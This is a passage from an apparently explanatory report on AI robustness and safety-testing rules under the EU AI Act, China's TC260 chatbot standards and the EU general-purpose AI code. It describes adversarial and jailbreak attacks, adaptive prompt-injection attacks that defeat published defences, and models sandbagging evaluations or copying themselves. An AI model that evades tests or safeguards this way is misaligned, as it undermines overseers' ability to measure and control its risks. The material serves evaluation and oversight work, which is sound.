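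The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may not fool the model. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel value that has changed too much. Testers repeat it from several random starting points, because one run can end at a point where no small step helps.

If an attack succeeds, the model is definitely vulnerable on that image. If it fails, a better attack may still exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it too high. An invented example with 1,000 test images shows how large the difference can be:

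| Test | Images still classified correctly | Conclusion about robust accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 930 | At most 93% |
| One gradient step | 850 | At most 85% |
| 100 small steps from 10 starting points | 720 | At most 72% |
| Certified bound | 610 | At least 61% |

With a threshold of 80%, the model passes the one-step test and fails the stronger one. Article 9 does not specify an attack, so a company could meet its own threshold by choosing the weaker test. The threshold should therefore specify the attack, the computing effort and the percentage.

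Some defences make attacks fail in testing without making the model more robust. For example, a developer can round pixel values before the network reads them. Small changes then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still fool the model. Warning signs include an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeding more often than one with full access to the network, and accuracy staying high even when the tester allows enormous changes to the input. Tamponi and colleagues warn that poor-quality data in adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, can make the model look more robust than it is when testers use weaker attacks. They count projected gradient descent among the weaker attacks, so an engineer should not rely on it alone.

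A certified bound works in the opposite direction, by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer. One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. In a tiny network with inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, let

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and score = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.7

The score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3. If each input can change by 0.1, *h*₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and *h*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Combining the worst values gives 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the method cannot rule out a wrong answer.

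The model is in fact safe here. *h*₁ reaches its lowest value only when *x*₁ is 0.9, and *h*₂ reaches its highest only when *x*₁ is 1.1, so the two cannot occur together. Over this range the score equals 2*x*₂ − 0.7, which never falls below 0.1. More precise methods account for such dependencies, but they need more computation and may be impractical for large networks. A gap between the certified bound and the best attack, like the one between 61% and 72% in the table, is therefore normal, and an engineer should report both figures. A certificate also covers only the changes in its definition, so proof against small pixel changes provides no assurance about a different scanner.

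Making a model more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tamponi and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, so the company has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

### What the engineer files

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must include the test procedures and data, the metrics and why they suit the system, the test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The company also has to explain any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, which would include accuracy lost for robustness.

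For the three-entry loan model, the evidence on adversarial examples might look like this:

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A coached applicant knows the weights and can change income and savings by up to 0.15 each; debts come from the credit bureau |
| Test protocol | 600 past applications that ended in default and that the model refuses; exact calculation of the worst change; pass if the lower end of the 95% interval for the share still refused is above 90% |
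| Results | The model still refuses 558, or 93%; the interval runs from 90.7% to 94.8%; pass |
| Residual risk | About 7% of these applicants could get a loan by changing their entries |
| Control | The bank verifies income and savings for approved applicants who score below 0.45 |
| Supporting records | Model version, data, code, logs, signed report, cybersecurity measures |

The bank's check is based on the threat model. An applicant who deserves a score of zero or less can gain at most 0.45, so anyone approved because of that gain will be among the people the bank checks. The company has to include this check in the instructions for use, because the bank may otherwise approve those applicants automatically.

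This table would be a small part of the file, which also has to describe the company's cybersecurity measures and its whole risk management system. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create, and outside assessors must accept it. Article 11 requires the file to give authorities and assessors enough information to judge compliance, but does not require the company to publish it. A rejected applicant will therefore not see the 7% figure, whereas a job applicant in New York can read an employer's impact ratios.

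### The missing standards

The EU planned to make "appropriate" more precise through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

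The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. It can help a company organise its work, but engineers still need to know which attacks to run and how many failures to accept.

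The drafts closest to those questions are still in progress. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that drafts on cybersecurity and risk management were open for public comment until 30 July. A draft on computer vision had completed public comment. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that a standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well, and that any comments would be held for the next edition. This is a reasonable response to the delay, but if someone points out during the consultation that a test uses a weak attack, companies may have to work with that test until the next edition.

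Even finished standards may be too general. Tamponi and colleagues note that a technical report already adopted in Europe defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. The report describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for neural networks but doesn't specify when to use each one. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to detailed ones for each field, and they want a shared collection of methods that companies can add to. Their criticism is convincing because the kidney and tuberculosis classifiers needed different tests. But separate standards for every field would take years, and the standards bodies have struggled to finish the general ones. A general standard could more quickly require every company to justify its allowed changes, use several strong attacks and report the effort behind them.

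Who writes these texts is also in dispute. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that private standards bodies were developing rules with far-reaching effects without enough transparency or accountability. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, since the Commission had taken concrete steps. The Ombudswoman nevertheless asked for more openness, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later. The complaint matters for engineers because technical choices, such as an attack or a threshold, also affect how much risk other people bear.

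The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published guides that came out of a trial programme with twelve high-risk systems. They include guides on robustness, cybersecurity and technical documentation. The robustness guide has no legal force, but engineers can use it until the European standards arrive.

### The new dates and the argument over them

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

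Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The EU delayed the rules mainly because companies lacked the standards and, in some countries, the authorities they needed. A company that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them under a later standard, and two national authorities might have judged the same file differently. Banks were among those that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have gone further. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because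 they mostly postpone the requirements.

The argument against the delay is that untested systems will affect people in the meantime. Banks, employers and schools can use high-risk systems for another 16 months without the evidence that Article 9 requires. The exemption for existing systems makes this worse, because a company that sells its first unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. If the company then learns that the model is easy to fool, it may hesitate to replace it, since a significant change would make all the requirements apply.

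The missing standards justify leniency about how companies test more than they justify postponing the testing. The Act never made harmonised standards compulsory, and Annex IV requires companies that do not use them to describe their own solutions. Even without the standards, a company could have set a threshold, run a strong attack and kept a signed report in 2026. The EU could have required this on the original date and postponed only the penalties for choosing an unsuitable method.

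The Commission had proposed that the rules apply 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but may come before the standards are ready. An engineer working towards December 2027 should therefore choose a metric and threshold now, and leave time to repeat the tests if a standard requires different ones.

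## China's question banks and pass rates for chatbots

Since February 2024, engineers in China have had numerical limits on how many failures to accept from a chatbot, while engineers in the EU are still waiting for standards that set such limits. China's limits come from a technical document by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and numbered TC260-003. Most of them reappear in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

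The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so a company may in principle ignore it. The standard still matters because it supports a procedure that companies must complete before they launch a chatbot. Article 17 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for it.

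### Filing and registration

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company goes through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that has trained its own model files the service and submits a safety assessment. A company that only calls a model that another company has filed follows a lighter process, called registration. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

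朱 and 吕 (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article from a Chinese law firm, that writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents usually leaves the product in the registration route. Substantial retraining can require a new filing, but no public rule specifies how much retraining is substantial. A chatbot that only employees can use normally needs neither filing nor registration.

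The CAC began a campaign in April 2026 that prioritized missing filings and registrations. At the end of that month, there were 868 filings and 530 registrations, and both totals grew quickly over the next six months. The campaign probably contributed, although some of the growth must have come from new products.

Officials run their own tests in addition to the company's assessment, so meeting the published numbers is not enough. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the CAC was testing models on political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed its first round for reasons it could not work out, and passed later after some guesswork.

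### The test specification

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks, and an answer is acceptable if it contains none of them. The main tests are as follows.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
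| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

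TC260-003 contains the same percentages but has separate 90% tests for keyword searches and for classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The 2025 standard combines them into one software check. It also moves the sample sizes, question banks and refusal rates into an appendix "for reference", but keeps the 90% mark in the main requirements. A company that used a smaller sample could defend it more easily than before, but would still have to convince the officials who review its filing.

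The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot meet it by adding a filter that blocks bad answers. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that some companies replace problematic answers in real time. Users may therefore see fewer bad answers than the test finds.

Training data goes through an earlier check as well. The company samples each source, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use the source. It then filters what remains and runs the two sampling tests in the table. The pass mark is stricter for software, which probably recognises fewer problems than a careful reader does. With a 98% pass mark, a company with 10 million documents would have to check a million of them and could pass with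 20,000 bad ones in that sample.

### Political content

The 31 risks include political speech. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

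The eight "core values" risks include terrorism, pornography, ethnic hatred, inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image. An accurate answer about government abuses could fail on the last of these. According to Euronews, popular Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests because of these regulations. In *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, Woo (2025) compares the system to dictating the ingredients of a dish and then tasting it before anyone serves it.

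A single pass rate therefore combines protection from harm with political censorship. A model that scores 94% might avoid slurs and protect private data, or it might be better at repeating official positions.

The list also has no separate category for help with weapons or cyberattacks. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to malware, to biological and chemical weapons, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits this passage.

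### What the engineers do

Suppose a company has trained its own model for a travel chatbot and now has to assess it. The engineers begin with the main question bank, which needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 "core values" and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870 of the bank's 2,000.

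That decision can determine the result. Say the model answers 80% of "core values" questions acceptably and 97% of all others:

| Bank of 2,000 questions | "Core values" questions | Other questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra questions all on other risks | 400 | 1,600 | 93.6% |
| Extra questions all on "core values" | 1,270 | 730 | 86.2% |

The same model passes with one question bank and fails with the other. Wording also matters, because a model can handle a blunt request for a racist joke more easily than a story that gradually leads to one.

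**Labelling the answers.** The engineers write instructions for recognising each of the 31 risks, and reviewers use them to judge 1,000 answers. For the software check, the company needs a classifier or a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. A keyword search will flag an answer that explains why a slur is offensive and miss the same slur with one character changed. A classifier can do better, but its mistakes affect the score. If 88% of answers are acceptable, and the classifier misses 30% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, the measured rate is 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.30, or 90.7%. A model that should fail then appears to pass, so human review is essential.

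**Balancing refusals.** To discourage blanket refusals, the standard has a bank of questions that the model should answer. It covers topics including China's political system, history, ethnicity and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. These are close to the topics that the model has to treat carefully, so simply blocking sensitive words will not work:

| Version of the chatbot | Refused, of 300 it should refuse | Refused, of 300 it should answer | Result |
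|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 291 (97%) | 27 (9%) | Fails |
| Lenient | 276 (92%) | 9 (3%) | Fails |
| Retrained on similar questions that need opposite treatment | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes |

Making the model stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The retrained version can distinguish a question about the history of a rebellion from a request for help starting one.

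The standard does not define a refusal, so the engineers also have to decide how to count a reply that politely changes the subject. Because the travel chatbot is a specialised model, the company can leave health out of the bank of questions to answer if health is outside the chatbot's field, but it must then add health questions to the bank of questions to refuse.

Under TC260-003, the company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. The company records a result for each provision, with evidence, and explains any failure. The assessment can conclude that the service only partially meets the requirements, in which case officials have to decide what to do. At least three responsible people sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment. One person may sign in two of these roles.

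An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, quoted by The Decoder, said the process took months of trial and error. After launch, companies should still update their question banks at least once a month and must have a procedure for reassessing their models after important changes.

### The chance that a borderline service passes

If a service gives an acceptable answer with probability *p* and the answers are independent, its chance of passing one sample of 1,000 is the probability of at least 900 acceptable answers:

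P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 900 to 1,000

C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are acceptable. The last column below gives the chance of passing two independent samples, one judged by people and one by software, if the software judges answers as people do.

| True share of acceptable answers | Passes one sample | Passes both samples |
|---|---|---|
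| 88% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A sample of 1,000 therefore reliably distinguishes a service at 88% from one at 92%, but chance matters more closer to the 90% standard. A service at 89% passes a single sample about one time in six, and a service at 91% fails about one time in eight.

These figures assume a very large bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, each sample covers half of it, so chance affects the result less. If models' answers do not vary between runs, a model that answers 91% of the bank's questions acceptably will pass a sample about 95% of the time, and a model at 89% will pass about 9% of the time.

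A company that assesses itself can also repeat the test if it fails. With five independent samples from a large bank, a service that answers acceptably 89% of the time has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. Neither document limits the number of attempts or requires the company to report them all. To be 95% confident that a service's true rate is above 90%, an assessor would need at least 916 acceptable answers in a single sample.

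A chatbot can also pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. The questions are meant to probe for risky output, so ordinary users will see a much lower rate of bad answers. But if a chatbot handles a million questions a day and one in 1,000 resembles those in the bank, a 10% failure rate means 100 bad answers a day before filtering.

These failures can all concern the same risk, because the standard sets no minimum score for each risk. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern privacy, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, so a model could fail them all and lose only one percentage point.

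### How Chinese models do on other tests

The published list of risks lets outside researchers build their own tests. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) used the TC260-003 categories to evaluate ten Chinese models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) covered all 31 risks with 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English. It also included an adversarial version of these cases, made with common jailbreak methods that the official specification does not require.

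Scores can vary widely between tests. The Decoder reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave a chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The laboratory's questions may have been much harder than those on the official test, so ByteDance's chatbot could still meet the official 90% threshold. GPT-4o's score is so low that it probably reflects answers that are unacceptable under Chinese rules but ordinary elsewhere.

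The training seems to work as intended on politics. *Controlling information in the age of AI* compares three Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen and one from Baidu, on subjects the authorities consider sensitive. The testers asked questions in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three chatbots followed official narratives, and the testers also saw censorship in real time.

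Resistance to dangerous requests looks weaker. In *China's Global AI Firewall*, researchers at the China Media Project report that they easily obtained instructions for making drugs, explosives and other weapons from DeepSeek-R1, and got similar material from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max with a very simple jailbreak. These examples don't establish a failure rate or test the standard directly, since a model can answer plain questions acceptably and still fail when a prompt is designed to get around its safeguards. Still, the contrast with the political results is striking, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud both helped draft the 2025 standard.

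### Are fixed numbers worth having?

With a fixed specification, a small company knows how much work to plan, and an official can reject a report with only 200 sampled answers without debating what "appropriate" means. The ten-prompt memo that could satisfy NIST's framework would fail here. The limit on refusals is particularly useful. NIST's ARIA pilot also counted withheld answers as failures but did not cap them.

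Each company writes its own question bank, so the results are less comparable than they look. Two companies that both report 93% may have asked questions of very different difficulty. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) argues more generally that scores used for compliance must accurately reflect the safety properties they are meant to measure.

Developers can also train a model on the same questions used to assess it. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require a separate, unseen bank for the final assessment. Suppose the travel chatbot gives acceptable answers to 86% of questions. Engineers retrain it on the ones it failed, and its score on the same bank rises to 98%. On new questions it might reach only 88%. Monthly updates to the bank help, but the standard does not specify how many questions to replace,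 so a company could change only ten of its 2,000 questions.

Fixed questions also don't adapt as an opponent would. The 2025 standard requires companies to monitor for adversarial attacks, but it suggests checking compliance by reviewing documents and logs, without attacking the model.

In 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security inspected filed and registered services. It found that most operators concentrated their resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau said filing was an entry procedure, not proof of safety. The operators' focus on wrong answers is roughly what one would expect when the most visible test counts them, although the inspections do not show that the test caused it.

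Stricter enforcement is also uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, considers it unclear how enforceable the tougher measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. Some officials also hesitate to regulate chatbots too much because they fear holding back China's AI industry, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

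The numbers are still worth keeping as a minimum, and three inexpensive changes would make them more informative. Officials could draw some of the questions from a hidden bank, set a minimum score for each risk, and require companies to report every attempt. In July 2026 a TC260 working group met to discuss AI safety standards, and drafts of further standards in six areas were due for public comment, according to 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026).

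## Adversarial testing under the EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models concentrate on dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which China's chatbot standard does not test for. Unlike that standard, the EU's rules set no pass rates. The developer has to define acceptable risk, test its model against that definition and defend the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

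### From Article 55 to a code of practice

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act adds duties for the most capable of these models because of "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through everything built on the model. Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

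Article 55 doesn't specify who should attack the model, for how long or with what tools. Independent experts filled in many of these details in a code of practice, published in July 2025, which providers may use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the working groups for the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. A provider that signs agrees to write a safety framework, run lighter tests during development and complete a full risk assessment before release. The assessment must always cover four risks:

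- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model

Many of the methods must be "at least state-of-the-art". The chapter defines this as going beyond best practice, which is the method providers currently accept as best. Copying a competitor's test may therefore not be enough, and the duty becomes stricter as research improves.

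The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. According to the safety chapter, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

A provider outside the code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define "adequate". The provider could sensibly go through the code's safety chapter and record, for each measure, whether it does the same thing, does something else that works as well, or considers the measure irrelevant. For example, a provider that relies on its own staff instead of outside evaluators would need evidence that these staff can stop a release. Staying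 outside the code saves little work, but the provider can still argue for a different method.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter covers the model evaluations in a full risk assessment. An engineer could translate it into tasks like these:

| Item in Appendix 3 | What it requires | Engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test | Calculate the sample size, keep test material out of the training data, repeat runs, read the logs |
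| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | List how the test differs from real use and vary those conditions |
| Reproducibility | Other people can obtain consistent results | Save the model version, data, code and settings, and have a second team repeat the test |
| Elicitation | The test brings out the model's full ability | Remove refusals, add tools and increase computing until the score levels off |
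| Safeguards | The test shows how well protections work under attack | Pay skilled people to attack them and adapt to what they find |
| Teams and resources | Testers have expertise, access, time and computing | Reserve staff and computers, usually for at least 20 business days |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testers evaluate the model too | Advertise early and prepare secure access |

Test material that leaks into the training data can make a model look more capable than it is. Developers can put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in every test file and search the training data for it. If someone has removed the string from a copy, the search will miss that copy.

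Faults in the test can also hide a model's ability. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, but the logs show that 12 of the failures occurred because the test computer lost its connection. Without those 12 runs, the score is 60 of 88, or 68%. The chapter calls for engineering support to find such bugs.

External validity is harder because differences between a test and real use can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A practice computer network without defenders makes it look more dangerous, while a two-hour time limit makes it look less so. Engineers should record how each difference is likely to skew the result. For reproducibility, the chapter suggests giving the AI Office secure access to evaluation data, code and details of the test environment.

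**Elicitation.** A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero even if it could do the task. Testers therefore need a version with few or no safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model. They also give it tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act and try again. Samwald and colleagues also want testers to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

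Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. If a criminal group could buy a tool for €200, a test without that tool is too weak. Testers must also match the way customers are likely to use the model. Suppose the model completes 5% of tasks with one attempt per task, 15% with ten attempts and 25% with 100. The score is still rising, so the testers should try more attempts or allow for unmeasured ability.

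The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. If a model cannot do serious harm even without refusals, a modest test may be enough. If the provider relies on refusals to justify releasing the model, it must test them against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning (further training) that removes them. It must also consider whether the safeguards are likely to become less effective later.

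**Teams and resources.** A tester may qualify with a doctorate or equivalent experience, by having designed a recognised evaluation method, or with three years' work in a relevant field. The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested, because a good programmer may not recognise when an answer about biology would help someone cause harm. Where appropriate, testers get access to the model's internal calculations and its written reasoning.

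The code's example of at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods. It includes time to design, debug, run and analyse a test. A developer that finishes training on Monday and plans to release the model on Friday has not left enough time, unless the testers began with an earlier version. In that case, they should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Independent evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. Accepting a fee from the provider does not necessarily make an evaluator financially dependent, but a testing company that gets most of its income from one developer would be a questionable choice. The chapter sets no limit on that share.

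The provider can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified ones. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The provider can also do without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not create a materially different risk scenario. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have gone on sale before the chapter was published. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

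This exemption avoids repeating expensive tests for a smaller or weaker model. But providers may disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk, and the chapter does not clearly prevent an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one. Several small improvements could then add up without an outside test. The FDA's advice to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one would solve this problem. Here, the original could be the last model that outsiders tested.

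### Safeguards against attackers who adapt

The best reason to take the rule on adversarial pressure seriously is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

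Two of the defences tried to keep a model focused on the user's task when it reads text from a stranger. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attack that searched for weaknesses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In an online competition, more than 500 people produced 265 successful attacks against one of these defences and 178 against the other. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

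Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing defences with old attacks or with automated attacks that use little computing power. A defence can block every attack in a fixed set and still have the underlying weakness, as with the retailer's attack suite.

The 2025 results do not measure how often attacks succeed against commercial services. The researchers tested each defence separately, whereas a developer can combine several and close the accounts of people who keep attacking. The researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work and assumed plenty of computing power. This was reasonable for testing whether a defence can fail, but a real attacker may not have the same resources.

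In the chapter, Samwald and colleagues set the minimum for elicitation at what the relevant misusers could do. In the study, Nasr and colleagues ask how well a defence withstands the strongest attacker, with no artificial limit on computing. A developer can serve both purposes by letting strong attackers continue after the first hour and recording how much effort each success took. Reporting that attackers had no success in 20 hours and first succeeded after 70 is more useful than reporting only that the safeguards held.

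Under the code, a provider may also have to reopen its assessment and update its report on a model if new research seriously undermines earlier evaluations or introduces much better test methods. A provider that relied on one of the 12 defences should have retested its safeguards after reading the study.

### One evaluation plan

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and must assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks. All figures in this example are invented.

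In the risk scenario, five criminals with moderate technical skill and €50,000 use the model for three months to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. Testers use this description to decide which tools to give the model, how much computing power to buy and what harm to look for.

The testers build 60 practice networks that resemble hospital networks but have no connection to the internet or to real patient data. They use a version of the model without refusals, and count an attempt as successful if the model reaches a marked file. The model works alone, so the test may underestimate what it could do with help from the five criminals.

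**The risk tiers.** The code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer defines them before the test:

- Tier 1: the model breaks into fewer than 20% of the undefended practice networks. The developer may release it with ordinary safeguards.
- Tier 2: the model breaks into 20% or more of them. The developer may release it only if stronger safeguards pass an adversarial test.
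- Tier 3: the model breaks into 20% or more of the networks when they have active defenders. The developer will not release it.

The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the test and later improvements in the model. The developer therefore treats a tier as reached if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is above 15%, rather than 20%.

**The safeguard test.** The model's safeguards are its refusals and a separate monitor that blocks suspicious requests. Outside attackers get 60 harmful objectives and up to 20 hours for each. The safeguards pass if the upper end of the confidence interval for the attackers' success rate is below 10%, which allows at most one success in 60.

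| Test | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks, basic chat only | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1% to 14% | Tier 1 |
| Undefended networks, with tools and more computing | 15 of 60 | 25% | 15% to 38% | Tier 2 |
| Defended networks, with tools and more computing | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6% | Tier 3 not reached |
| Safeguards, first round | 11 of 60 | 18% | 10% to 30% | Fail |
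| Safeguards, second round | 1 of 60 | 2% | 0% to 9% | Pass |

The first two rows concern the same model. With weak elicitation, the developer would have put it in Tier 1 and never tested the stronger safeguards.

After the first safeguard test, the developer improves the monitor, brings in new attackers and sets new objectives for the second round. Engineers should also test refusals and monitoring together, because an attacker may find wording that gets past both. If refusals fail 5% of the time and the monitor misses 20% of harmful requests, the combined failure rate could be much higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two figures.

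The code requires an estimate of probability and severity, which may be a number or a description such as "moderate". The developer expects 200 groups like the one in the scenario to try the model each year. If a quarter of attempts would succeed without safeguards and 1 in 60 groups gets past the safeguards, about one attack a year would succeed (200 × 0.25 × 1/60). Using the upper ends of both intervals, the figure is almost seven.

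The developer had set a limit of two a year for the estimate that uses the upper ends of the ranges. It therefore offers the model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. If this leaves 20 criminal groups with access, the higher estimate falls to about 0.7 a year and the developer can proceed. The calculation is rough, because the groups that get past the checks may also be the most skilled at breaking into networks.

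A developer that calls the risk of attacks on hospitals "moderate" is still accepting some number of attacks. Writing that number down is uncomfortable, but unless the developer does, nobody can check whether it has changed.

**The model report.** Before release, the developer writes a report for the AI Office that explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. In this example, the justification would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way past the safeguards. The report must also cover:

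- the results of every relevant evaluation, including how the testers elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully elicited
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- the limits of the safeguards, which here should include the failed first round

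The AI Office normally gets the report by the release date, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the developer has to send an interim version without delay. The developer generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Opening this model to the general public would be another reason to update the report, because the estimate depends on limited access.

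### How published practice compares with the code

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a provider tests its models this well. The code requires a public summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the provider may remove sensitive details. A short public report therefore gives customers little reason for confidence, although the assessment behind it may be longer.

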